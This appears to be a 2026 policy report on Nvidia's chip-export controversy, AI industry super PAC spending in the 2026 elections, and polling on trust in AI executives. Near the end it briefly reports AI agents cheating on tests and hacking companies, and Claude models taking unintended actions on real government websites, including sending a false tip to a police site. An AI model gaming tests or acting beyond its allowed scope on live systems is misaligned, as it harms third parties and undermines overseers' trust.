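A year to the day after his private meeting with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, Huang testified in public to the whole committee. House investigators had already questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, told him he could be part of "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew", according to Hendrix's transcript of the hearing (2026). PBS News (2026) reports that senators from both parties asked about his knowledge of chips reaching China, the danger to national security and his relationship with Trump.

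Huang told Scott he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He denied that Nvidia had broken export law or knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who would divert them. He blamed a long supply chain in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell to data centres, who rent to others. That is a fair description of the business. A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

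Huang told the committee that Nvidia had inspected some shipments but that Megaspeed blocked other checks. He said Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then stopped the sales. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating. Teter had testified separately the day before, and the Associated Press described the two men's accounts as contradictory. The Business Times reports that a federal indictment has since alleged that Megaspeed helped divert technology to China, and that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

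Huang also told the senators that Nvidia had developed software called Fleet Intelligence to check where its chips are, and had created new compliance posts. In August 2025, while Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, the company had published a statement opposing "kill switches" and "backdoors" in chips. The two positions are compatible, because knowing where a chip is doesn't require the power to shut it down. But Huang said some customers and countries might refuse the software, which is a good argument for making it compulsory.

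On China, Huang repeated the argument he had made to Trump, that American companies should be free to sell older chips abroad if the government allowed it. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called this "totally unacceptable". Democrats asked about his gifts, and he confirmed that he had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump had phoned Huang twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board. Huang also had to explain these relationships, which he had spent two years building.

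### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies could legally get around the chip controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026, four days after Huang resigned, BIS released a rule to restrict this, which took effect on the 19th. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million points on the BIS performance scale, or about 760 H200s.

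The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for many buyers based in the United States. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Chip companies did get one thing they had wanted, the formal repeal of most of the Diffusion Rule.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. Agencies rarely disown their own rules like this, and it suggests that chip policy was being made outside Commerce. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce the week before of acting too late on exports to Megaspeed, and Trump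 suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Lutnick, who had been useful to Nvidia, had lost an argument inside the government while Huang was out of office and could not easily help him.

### How much did Huang's access achieve?

Several powerful officials had their own reasons for wanting to sell China older chips. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, thought American technology should become the world's standard. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, and Bessent treated the H20 as leverage in trade talks. Their motives make Huang look less important, but he had already been making Lutnick's argument in Washington for months and may have helped create their support.

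The timing is weaker evidence of Huang's influence than it looks. Three decisions to loosen the China controls came within five days of a White House meeting, but presidents often meet with an executive because a decision is near. The April dinner came days before the controls were tightened, and the Blackwell decision also went against Huang.

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, has been much less visible at Trump's side than Huang, but AMD got the same 15% deal as Nvidia in August 2025 and the same right to sell comparable chips that December. Huang's access to Trump therefore did not win Nvidia better terms than AMD's, though he may have won those terms for both companies.

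The evidence suggests that Huang affected when decisions came and what they cost Nvidia, and that he probably helped make a divided administration more willing to sell. It doesn't show that he could change Trump's mind when the president's senior advisers agreed with each other. He failed to get Blackwell exports approved in October 2025, when the advisers were united against them, but succeeded with the H200, on which they were divided.

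His influence in Congress depended even more on the White House. The Business Times credits anger at Huang with pushing lawmakers to back the three chip bills, which were all in the House's final version of the defence bill by 9 December. The scandal surely helped, but lawmakers had added the bills to the defence package four months before it began. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), House and Senate leaders had also agreed to include them before Scott, the last person whose approval they needed, gave it on the day of the hearing. The Business Times reports that Scott approved them before the hearing started, so nothing Huang said there could have changed his mind.

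The bill's main ban covers Blackwell, which Trump had already declined to sell. Faisal reports that the government still allows H200s into China case by case, so the largest concession Huang asked for could remain in place despite his disgrace and the new law.

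## What happened when AI money went into the 2026 elections?

In August 2025 a group of AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs meant to influence who would hold office next. They copied the method from the cryptocurrency industry.

### Copying Fairshake

Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, made its reputation in 2024. It raised a very large fund, spent heavily against a few politicians who wanted stricter rules, and gave smaller sums to friendly or persuadable candidates in both parties. According to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), crypto super PACs put $40.1 million into the Ohio Senate race, in which the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his seat. Fairshake also spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, boasted that being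 anti-crypto was a good way to end a career.

Fairshake's adverts mostly didn't mention crypto. They were meant to sway Ohio's voters, but also to warn other members of Congress, who could see Brown's defeat and change a vote even if Fairshake spent nothing in their states. His defeat was weaker evidence of Fairshake's influence than it seemed. Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points that year and Brown lost by less than 4, so Brown ran well ahead of his party's presidential candidate despite the $40 million. But politicians who fear losing their seats may not look closely at the margin.

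When Leading the Future launched, Fortune (2025) reported that one of its leaders was Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for Fairshake, and that Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $25 million. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The network's main super PAC had raised nearly $76 million by the end of June (Inc., 2026), so those four people seem to account for almost all of it.

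In April the network announced a much higher total, saying that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The affiliates include Build American AI, a dark money group. The total may also have included pledges that had not yet been paid, and one large pledge never was.

Leading the Future spends through Think Big to back Democrats and through American Mission to back Republicans. It wants light regulation and a single national standard, and says it supports AI rules as long as Congress takes the lead.

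Public First launched some months later to counter Leading the Future. Its leaders are Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. It copied the structure of having a super PAC for each party, with Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. The nonprofit behind them, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). A quarter of that came in the previous ten days, which the organisers credited to a backlash against Leading the Future.

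Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". The condition keeps Anthropic's own money out of campaign adverts. But if Public First Action was going to spend $40 million on public education anyway, the gifts freed the same amount of other donors' money for elections. If it would have spent nothing on education, the gifts freed no money for elections. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth, because the nonprofit doesn't publish a detailed budget or name its donors.

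Dario Amodei also personally gave the Public First network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore put their own money into election campaigns.

Both networks accept some safety rules and want to protect children online, so they differ less on policy than their fight suggests. They disagree most about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws.

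Smaller groups joined them. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, funded You Can Push Back, a super PAC that favours AI regulation. On the other side, Innovation Council Action pledged about $100 million, and its reported donors included the Winklevoss twins, who own a crypto exchange, according to The Next Web (2026).

Campaign Legal Center's total for AI money in the elections, more than $180 million, counts donations. The more common total, $79 million, counts what AI super PACs spent for or against candidates in races for 68 House and Senate seats up to election day. It comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that the writer Molly White runs using federal filings. The $79 million leaves out unspent money, adverts that don't name a candidate and all spending on state elections.

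### Meta and the state races

Meta mostly stayed out of the congressional races and set up its own committees for state races. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes super PACs that Meta funds in Texas and California, and another that Google and Meta both support. The New York Times reported in February that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state politics. Meta's California committee is called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. Meta also has one committee for Republicans, Forge the Future Project, and one for Democrats, Making Our Tomorrow.

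Meta's choice of state races makes sense because states have passed AI laws and Congress hasn't. A seat in a state legislature costs far less to contest than one in Congress, so a few hundred thousand dollars can make one donor the biggest spender in the race. Unlike Brockman's gifts, this is corporate money, so Meta can't describe it as one executive's private politics.

Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that by August, both sides of the AI debate were trying to influence state races as well as Congress. Leading the Future put money into the Florida governor's race. State spending is hard to add up because committees report it to many separate state systems.

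Earlier this year the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He then ran for the state Senate and talked openly about AI super PACs and the money of "tech oligarchs". He won in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and said he would keep working on AI. Fiefia had local advantages unrelated to AI, so his win shows only that a candidate can oppose the industry and still win.

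### The contest over Alex Bores

Jerry Nadler was retiring as congressman for New York's 12th district, which covers the middle of Manhattan, and whoever won the Democratic primary on 23 June was almost certain to win the seat. The candidates included Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former software engineer who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. In November 2025, Leading the Future had named him as its first target.

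Leading the Future's best-known adverts attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, the data analysis company whose software US immigration officers use. In a Democratic primary in Manhattan, that was a much more damaging subject than AI safety reports. Bores replied that he had quit over Palantir's immigration work. The attack was awkward for Leading the Future because one of its donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir.

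Bores told voters that the AI industry was trying to frighten other lawmakers out of regulating it, and the spending against him made him nationally known. Public First and Larsen then backed him. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, described the race as a proxy battle between two ideas of how government should treat AI.

Published counts of the spending differ by millions of dollars. Besides Brown and colleagues, Sledge and Sataua, the table uses Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026), Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* and Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026).

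| Date of count | Against Bores | For Bores | Committees counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $450,000 | Leading the Future's side and Public First's Democratic arm | Bloomberg Government |
| 4 June | $4.17 million | $5.50 million | Think Big against, three committees for | Transformer |
| 17 June | $7.6 million | More than $10 million | Think Big against, groups partly funded by Anthropic for | Brown and colleagues |
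| 26 June | $8 million | $19 million | Leading the Future against, all pro-regulation super PACs for | Rogelberg |
| 29 October | $21.3 million for both sides together | | The two main networks only | Sledge |
| 4 November | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million | The two main networks only | Sataua |

The totals differ mostly because they were counted on different dates. Leading the Future's spending nearly doubled between 4 and 17 June. The $15 million and $19 million totals for support for Bores differ because they include different committees. Larsen's You Can Push Back had spent $1.90 million by 4 June, and he then pledged $3.5 million more. A smaller group, Dream NYC, had spent $581,549. Together, these could easily account for the $4 million difference. Sledge's total is still about $2 million lower than Sataua's for what seem to be the same two networks, and neither explains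 why.

The best summary of the AI money in the race is about $8 million against Bores and $19 million for him, or about $15 million for him counting only Public First's spending. The side that wanted more regulation outspent the side that wanted less by roughly two to one. The $27 million total is about a third of what AI super PACs spent on congressional races in the whole election.

Other people spent heavily too. Outside groups put more than $40 million into the race, the most in any House primary this year. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman.

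Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores, whom Leading the Future had spent $8 million to stop, came second. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Like Bores, he favours regulating AI. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, an issue on which he may go further than Bores.

Vlasto told Axios that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Nathan Calvin of Encode said Bores had been polling in single digits before the super PAC attacked him, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning.

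Calvin is probably right that the attack helped Bores at first, since it brought him publicity that a little-known assemblyman could never have bought. But he exaggerates in crediting the backlash with Bores's whole rise, because $19 million of friendly advertising must have caused much of it. In a race that close, either the $8 million of attacks or Bloomberg's $10 million could have lost Bores the seat, and nobody has the evidence to choose between the two explanations.

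Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians that Leading the Future would go after anyone who pushed AI regulation without consulting the industry, and that Public First would defend them. On that view, Leading the Future partly succeeded because Bores lost, and Public First could not claim to have elected a champion of AI regulation.

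### The protest inside OpenAI

Some of Bores's donors worked for OpenAI, whose president was helping to pay for the campaign against him. By 4 June, Transformer's tracker showed 21 contributions to Bores from OpenAI employees, worth $57,500, and 56 from Anthropic employees, worth $186,000.

Although Brockman had given the money as an individual, some employees saw the donation as an attempt by the company's leadership to block AI regulation, the Wall Street Journal reported. Lovely (2026), who obtained internal Slack messages, reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed staff a draft of a public statement about the donation on 1 June. In the final version, OpenAI said that it did not direct Leading the Future or know about its operations, and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

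Some researchers were pleased with the statement. Shantanu Jain pointed out that it criticised the super PAC's tactics and that congressional staff could now read it. But it left out the role of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who was one of the people who advised on setting up the network, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The article also reports that some AI policy people believe Lehane picked Vlasto to help lead it, though that claim is second-hand. Lehane's advisory role alone makes it misleading to present the super PAC as created entirely outside the company, even if OpenAI has never controlled how it spends money.

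Ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how much the super PAC reflected on the company and distracted people. He said that he and his wife had given $25 million and had no plans to give more. Leading the Future had been promising a second $25 million from them, and told the New York Times in February that it would arrive by the end of March. The public did not learn that the money wasn't coming until 30 September, when the Times published the message. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) gives the timeline.

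In July a group of employees went further and said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that describes itself as a group of workers and activists. Guardrails Alliance hoped to raise $15 million but had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, about a hundredth of what the main Leading the Future super PAC had. Contributors who listed OpenAI as their employer also gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates for Congress, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, according to Inc.

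Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's reversal. His message supports that, since he cited the effect on colleagues as a reason for regret. But the second gift was more than two months late when he wrote the message, and he had said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. He may have been losing interest before the protest peaked. The staff's main achievement was probably getting his commitment in writing, which made it embarrassing for him to change his mind again during the autumn campaign.

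At the start of October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) treated this as a confession, but Altman hadn't funded Leading the Future, so he was mostly describing a colleague's failure. The evidence at that point came from the primaries in New York and Illinois. In Illinois, AI and crypto groups had spent nearly $20 million in March and mostly lost, according to Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*. The general election a month after Altman's remark gave his judgement much better support.

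### The general election

The AI groups spent less after New York. Their super PACs had spent more than $50 million on federal races by late June and $55.5 million by mid-August. They spent only about $23 million more in the final eleven weeks, when campaigns usually spend the most. Sledge found that only 5% of the two main networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. On 26 October, Leading the Future still had $34 million across its network.

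Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI that threatened their jobs. That may well be why they held back. A more mundane explanation is that a group trying to befriend both parties has little to gain from a toss-up race, because the candidate it opposes could win and sit in the next Congress as an enemy. Primaries in safe seats don't have this problem, since the winner's party is already known.

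Leading the Future's adverts also tended to avoid AI. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advert for Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate, that called him a "MAGA warrior", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The closest it came to mentioning AI was a line about investing in technology to "defeat China".

The industry's largest spending on a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where American Mission and a pro-data-centre super PAC called Building the Future put $4.8 million into supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Part of that money went to her primary runoff. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her 51.1% to 46.7%, becoming the first Democrat the state had elected to the Senate since 1998. The morning after the election, White (2026) put the spending at nearly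 $4.1 million in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, perhaps because her count covered fewer of the payments.

The table lists other close races with substantial AI money, using figures from Sataua and White.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montana, 1st district | American Mission spent $590,428 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary, and Guardrails Alliance later spent $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
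| Florida, 25th district | Think Big spent $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), and Defending Our Values spent $857,426 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First's network spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First's network spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
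| Nebraska, Senate | Defending Our Values spent $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future spent just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future spent $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |

Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group separate from the two main networks, also backed Republican Senate candidates who lost in Iowa and Kansas. Its Kansas advert praised AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit.

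Party explains these results better than AI policy does. It was a very good year for Democrats, and nearly every losing candidate in the table was a Republican, whichever side of the AI debate had backed them. Public First lost in Florida even though it outspent Leading the Future there by more than three to one. In Colorado it supported the Democratic side, which was winning almost everywhere.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). That description fits South Carolina and Montana, but Public First's own candidates in Florida, Alabama and New York also lost. Leading the Future's public case remained the one Vlasto had made in June, that it was backing supporters of a national framework. It can still point to many friendly members of the next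 Congress because most of the roughly $10 million it spent on the general election went to safe seats.

### Why a win rate says little

Fairshake's spokesman said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that most of those wins came in races that were not close. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost, largely because crypto groups spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate and he won.

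The 92% success rate is weak evidence that the adverts worked. Suppose a super PAC whose adverts had no effect backed the same 74 favourites and chose sides in the 18 close races by tossing a coin. On average it would win 74 plus 9, or 83 of the 92 races, a success rate of 90%.

The same is true of the AI and crypto groups combined. Races whose outcome was never in doubt made up 61% of the contests they entered but received only 18% of the money. A win rate counts each race once, so a $150,000 cheque to an incumbent who is bound to win counts as much as the $64 million in Ohio. Weighting the results by dollars corrects this, but it still doesn't measure influence.

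The losses are poor evidence of the money's effect too. By the morning after the election, the side that crypto and AI groups backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been called. The groups had mostly backed Republicans in those races, and many of their candidates might have lost by more without the money. Fairshake made the opposite mistake in 2024 by taking credit for Brown's defeat in a state that was moving towards the Republicans.

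Measuring the effect of AI money requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Researchers could take Republicans in seats that forecasters rated equally close, some with AI money and some without, and compare how far each finished from their polling before the adverts began. The national swing would affect both groups, so it would cancel out. The comparison would still be imperfect, because super PACs may pick candidates whose private polling looks good. The cleanest method is to run adverts in television markets chosen at random and compare the votes there with those elsewhere. A super PAC could easily do this, but it might find that its donors' money had made no difference.

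In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who ran the experiment on donors' access to congressional offices, pooled 49 field experiments on campaigning. They found that, on average, campaign contact and advertising changed almost nobody's choice in general elections, where most voters already follow their party. Primaries are different because the candidates share a party and many voters know little about them. Crypto's results this year fit that pattern, with $30.8 million of its $48.5 million in competitive primaries going to winners. If AI groups want to change who sits in Congress, spending early made sense. Their trouble in New York was that two rival sets of AI donors paid for opposite messages.

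If the money is mainly meant to frighten lawmakers, election results may also be the wrong place to look for its effect. A better test would compare state legislators who hoped to run for Congress with colleagues who did not, and check whether the first group sponsored fewer AI safety bills after November 2025, when Leading the Future named Bores as a target. Nobody has published that comparison. Lasher and Fiefia both campaigned for AI rules and won, which should have weakened the threat, but neither was the target of an $8 million campaign.

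## Do the public and lawmakers believe AI executives?

Party explained so much of November's vote that the results show little about what Americans think of AI companies. Polls are a better guide, but they measure opinion of AI, trust in its makers and trust in particular executives, which are different things. Someone can use ChatGPT every day, think OpenAI is reckless and have no idea who Sam Altman is. News reports often treat the three measures as a single attitude, though the numbers for each are quite different.

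### Opinion of AI

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), written for the research website Our World in Data, compares five surveys that recruited people at random. Roser left out polls whose panels anyone can join. Every survey found more negative views than positive ones. The table shows four of them. In the fifth, a Gallup survey of 3,270 adults in May, 9% chose the positive answer.

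| Survey | Sample and date (2026) | What it asked | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 1,397 adults, March | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, June | Whether AI's growing use in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adults, June–July | Whether AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative or positive | 39% | 18% |
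| Ipsos, for ABC News and the Washington Post | 2,545 adults, October | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% | 42% |

The share of positive answers ranges from 9% to 42%, largely because the surveys offered different answer choices. More than a third of people chose the middle answer in the Pew and Annenberg surveys, while nearly everyone in the Ipsos survey chose a side. Strong opinions are mostly negative. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. Yet people were evenly split on whether AI was good or bad for them personally, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

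When Pew first asked its question in November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited (Euronews, 2026). The 2021 wording included a short definition of AI, so the result is not perfectly comparable with this year's 52%. The figure was 38% in December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, then rose to 52% by August 2023 and has hardly moved since. The biggest recent change is among adults under 30. In that group, 55% are now more concerned than excited, its first majority.

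Some recent polling has moved in AI's favour. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Sampling error could account for much of that shift, but the result is hard to reconcile with a collapse in public opinion.

Poll answers about human extinction depend heavily on the wording. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe in the risk, but people can be somewhat concerned about a potential threat that they think is very unlikely. In an October Ipsos poll, only 33% said there was a high risk of human extinction from AI.

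### Trust in the companies

Pollsters ask about AI far more often than about the companies that make it. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI and 35% trusted it, but the question was about the technology. Someone might distrust a chatbot because it invents facts and still think well of the company that made it.

The best evidence on companies comes from the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of the reputations of the most visible brands. Axios (2026) reports that Anthropic ranked 15th in May. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and the gap was 12 points in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also widened. Anthropic's was only 1 point, according to The Washington Times (2026), but 2026 was its first year in the poll, so there is no earlier gap to compare it with. The ranking came out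 before the summer's safety incidents.

A company can therefore have a good reputation in a country that dislikes its technology. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) suggests this is because people most readily credit AI companies with practical benefits, such as help with finding information and with scientific research.

Frequent AI users view the technology more favorably than non-users do, but most still want more regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that frequent users were evenly divided on AI's impact, with 29% positive and 29% negative, while people who had not used it in the past month were 9% positive and 54% negative. But 63% of frequent users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, close to the 71% of non-users. In August, Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) found that 72% of Americans,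 and 78% of the most frequent users, supported pausing or slowing AI development so that people could evaluate each model more carefully.

### Ratings of named executives

The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against the largest technology companies, has published two polls that named executives (Tech Oversight Project 2025, 2026). In April 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 2,000 adults how favourably they viewed each executive, and published Altman's ratings in *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026).

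| Executive | Poll | Favourable | Unfavourable | Not sure or not familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Tech Oversight Project, June 2025 | 14% | 50% | 36% |
| Altman | Verasight, April 2026 | 18% | 28% | 31% |
| Amodei | Verasight, April 2026 | 12% | 13% | 50% |
| Huang | Verasight, April 2026 | 18% | 12% | 45% |
| Zuckerberg | Tech Oversight Project, June 2025 | 15% | 74% | 11% |
| Zuckerberg | Tech Oversight Project, December 2025 | 33% | 49% | 18% |

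These figures do not show a trend. Zuckerberg's unfavourable rating fell from 74% to 49% in six months, and nothing he did in that time could plausibly have won over a quarter of the country. Most of the change must come from how the two polls chose people and asked the question. Altman's apparent improvement is just as doubtful, because Verasight offered a neutral answer and 24% of people chose it.

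Comparisons within one poll are safer than comparisons between polls. Of the three executives in Verasight's survey, only Huang had more admirers than critics, but the survey took place seven months before he resigned over his personal conduct. Half the country had never heard of Amodei, whose warnings get much of Washington's attention. Musk has more devoted fans than any of the three. In YouGov's survey *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), 13% of adult citizens had a very favourable view of him in January, about twice the share for Altman or Huang in Verasight's survey.

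A question about trust produces a different ranking. In August, a CNBC and Generation Lab poll asked 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine leaders of the industry. Satya Nadella of Microsoft ranked first (35%), followed by Altman (31%), Musk (30%), Zuckerberg (29%), Huang, Sundar Pichai (26%) and Amodei (24%), according to TechSpot. Amodei's low score probably reflects obscurity as much as distrust, since few people say they trust someone they haven't heard of. His company's reputation suggests that people who know its work are not especially hostile.

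Distrust of executives doesn't mean people trust the government instead. In the June 2025 poll, respondents were asked whom they trusted most to make policy on subjects like AI: the federal government, state governments or big technology executives. Only 24% chose the federal government.

### What lawmakers and officials say

*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article from late October, reported that lawmakers and congressional staff in both parties wished the founders of AI companies would talk less. Their main complaint was that executives alternate between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in the same appearance. John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, said it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans" than the AI industry.

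Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, complained directly to Amodei in an October letter, objecting to his "panic-inducing commentary" and saying his instinct was "to wreak havoc on the public SI discourse". Ro Khanna, a California Democrat in the House, was annoyed for nearly the opposite reason, that executives such as Altman were telling the world to accept some bad outcomes for the sake of the benefits. He said people could not trust billionaires to keep them safe.

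No executive could satisfy both Moreno and Khanna, because Moreno disbelieves the warnings, or at least dislikes their effect, while Khanna thinks the companies take the dangers too lightly. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, cares little about what the executives say. He told Axios that Americans hated seeing Trump "cozying up to tech billionaires", and that Democrats should campaign against the industry's political money and its data centres.

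Curi relied partly on unnamed people close to the White House and Congress, who may have been settling scores. The annoyance had also cost the executives little access. Semafor's Ashley Gold found on the eve of the White House accord that visiting technology executives were more likely to be guests of honour than targets (*AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, 2026). Gold judged that Trump planned to appoint an AI czar to smooth over the industry's bad publicity, and doubted it would work (*New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, 2026). By then the industry was already bracing for a Democratic Congress, Gold reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (2026).

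State lawmakers reacted more to the accidents than to the executives. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind the three strongest state laws called reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies "a warning shot to us all". Alex Bores, one of New York's sponsors, also distrusted OpenAI in particular. In response to a blog post by Chris Lehane, he said that the company's policy proposals were vague and that it ultimately wanted to block states from regulating. OpenAI told Axios that it had worked with both parties, the administration and state governments across the country.

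### Anthropic's late disclosure

The officials' most concrete grievance was that Anthropic had not told them its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In one July case, which Fortune reported in October, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders.

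Amodei did not mention any of these incidents at the White House lunch on 29 September. Anthropic told US officials about them on Thursday 8 October and published a blog post the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Axios. Friday evening is a traditional time to release bad news. Curi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both prefer Friday nights and weekends, and that regulators wondered whether the companies were trying to protect their coming share sales or were just inexperienced.

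Anthropic responds that it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it finished reviewing the incidents. It also says it is working with the White House's SI Force on a process for reporting incidents. AI companies have been asking for clearer reporting rules and don't find the administration's process straightforward.

It is reasonable to check the facts before telling a president that your product has interfered with a government website. But the accord Amodei signed that day included a promise to work to prevent this kind of accident. Mentioning that a review was in progress would have done him little harm and spared Anthropic much suspicion nine days later. The accusation that he hid something depends on how much he knew on 29 September, which Curi does not report.

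The episode also shows a problem with the advice to keep quiet. Officials who wanted Amodei to stop talking about danger were angry that he had said nothing about a particular danger. They seem to want early, private reports of specific accidents and fewer public speeches about catastrophe. That request is sensible, though it would leave the public knowing less.

Anthropic's leaked bill made matters worse that month, and Curi reports that the company's partial retreat from it increased distrust in Washington.

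### Employees who go further than their leaders

Employees can check an executive's statements against what they see at work, so their public letters carry some weight. In February 2026, more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The Pentagon was negotiating with both companies at the time, so the signers were asking their employers to risk government business in support of a competitor. They accused the government of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", Engadget reported. Altman then told his staff that OpenAI would draw the same red lines.

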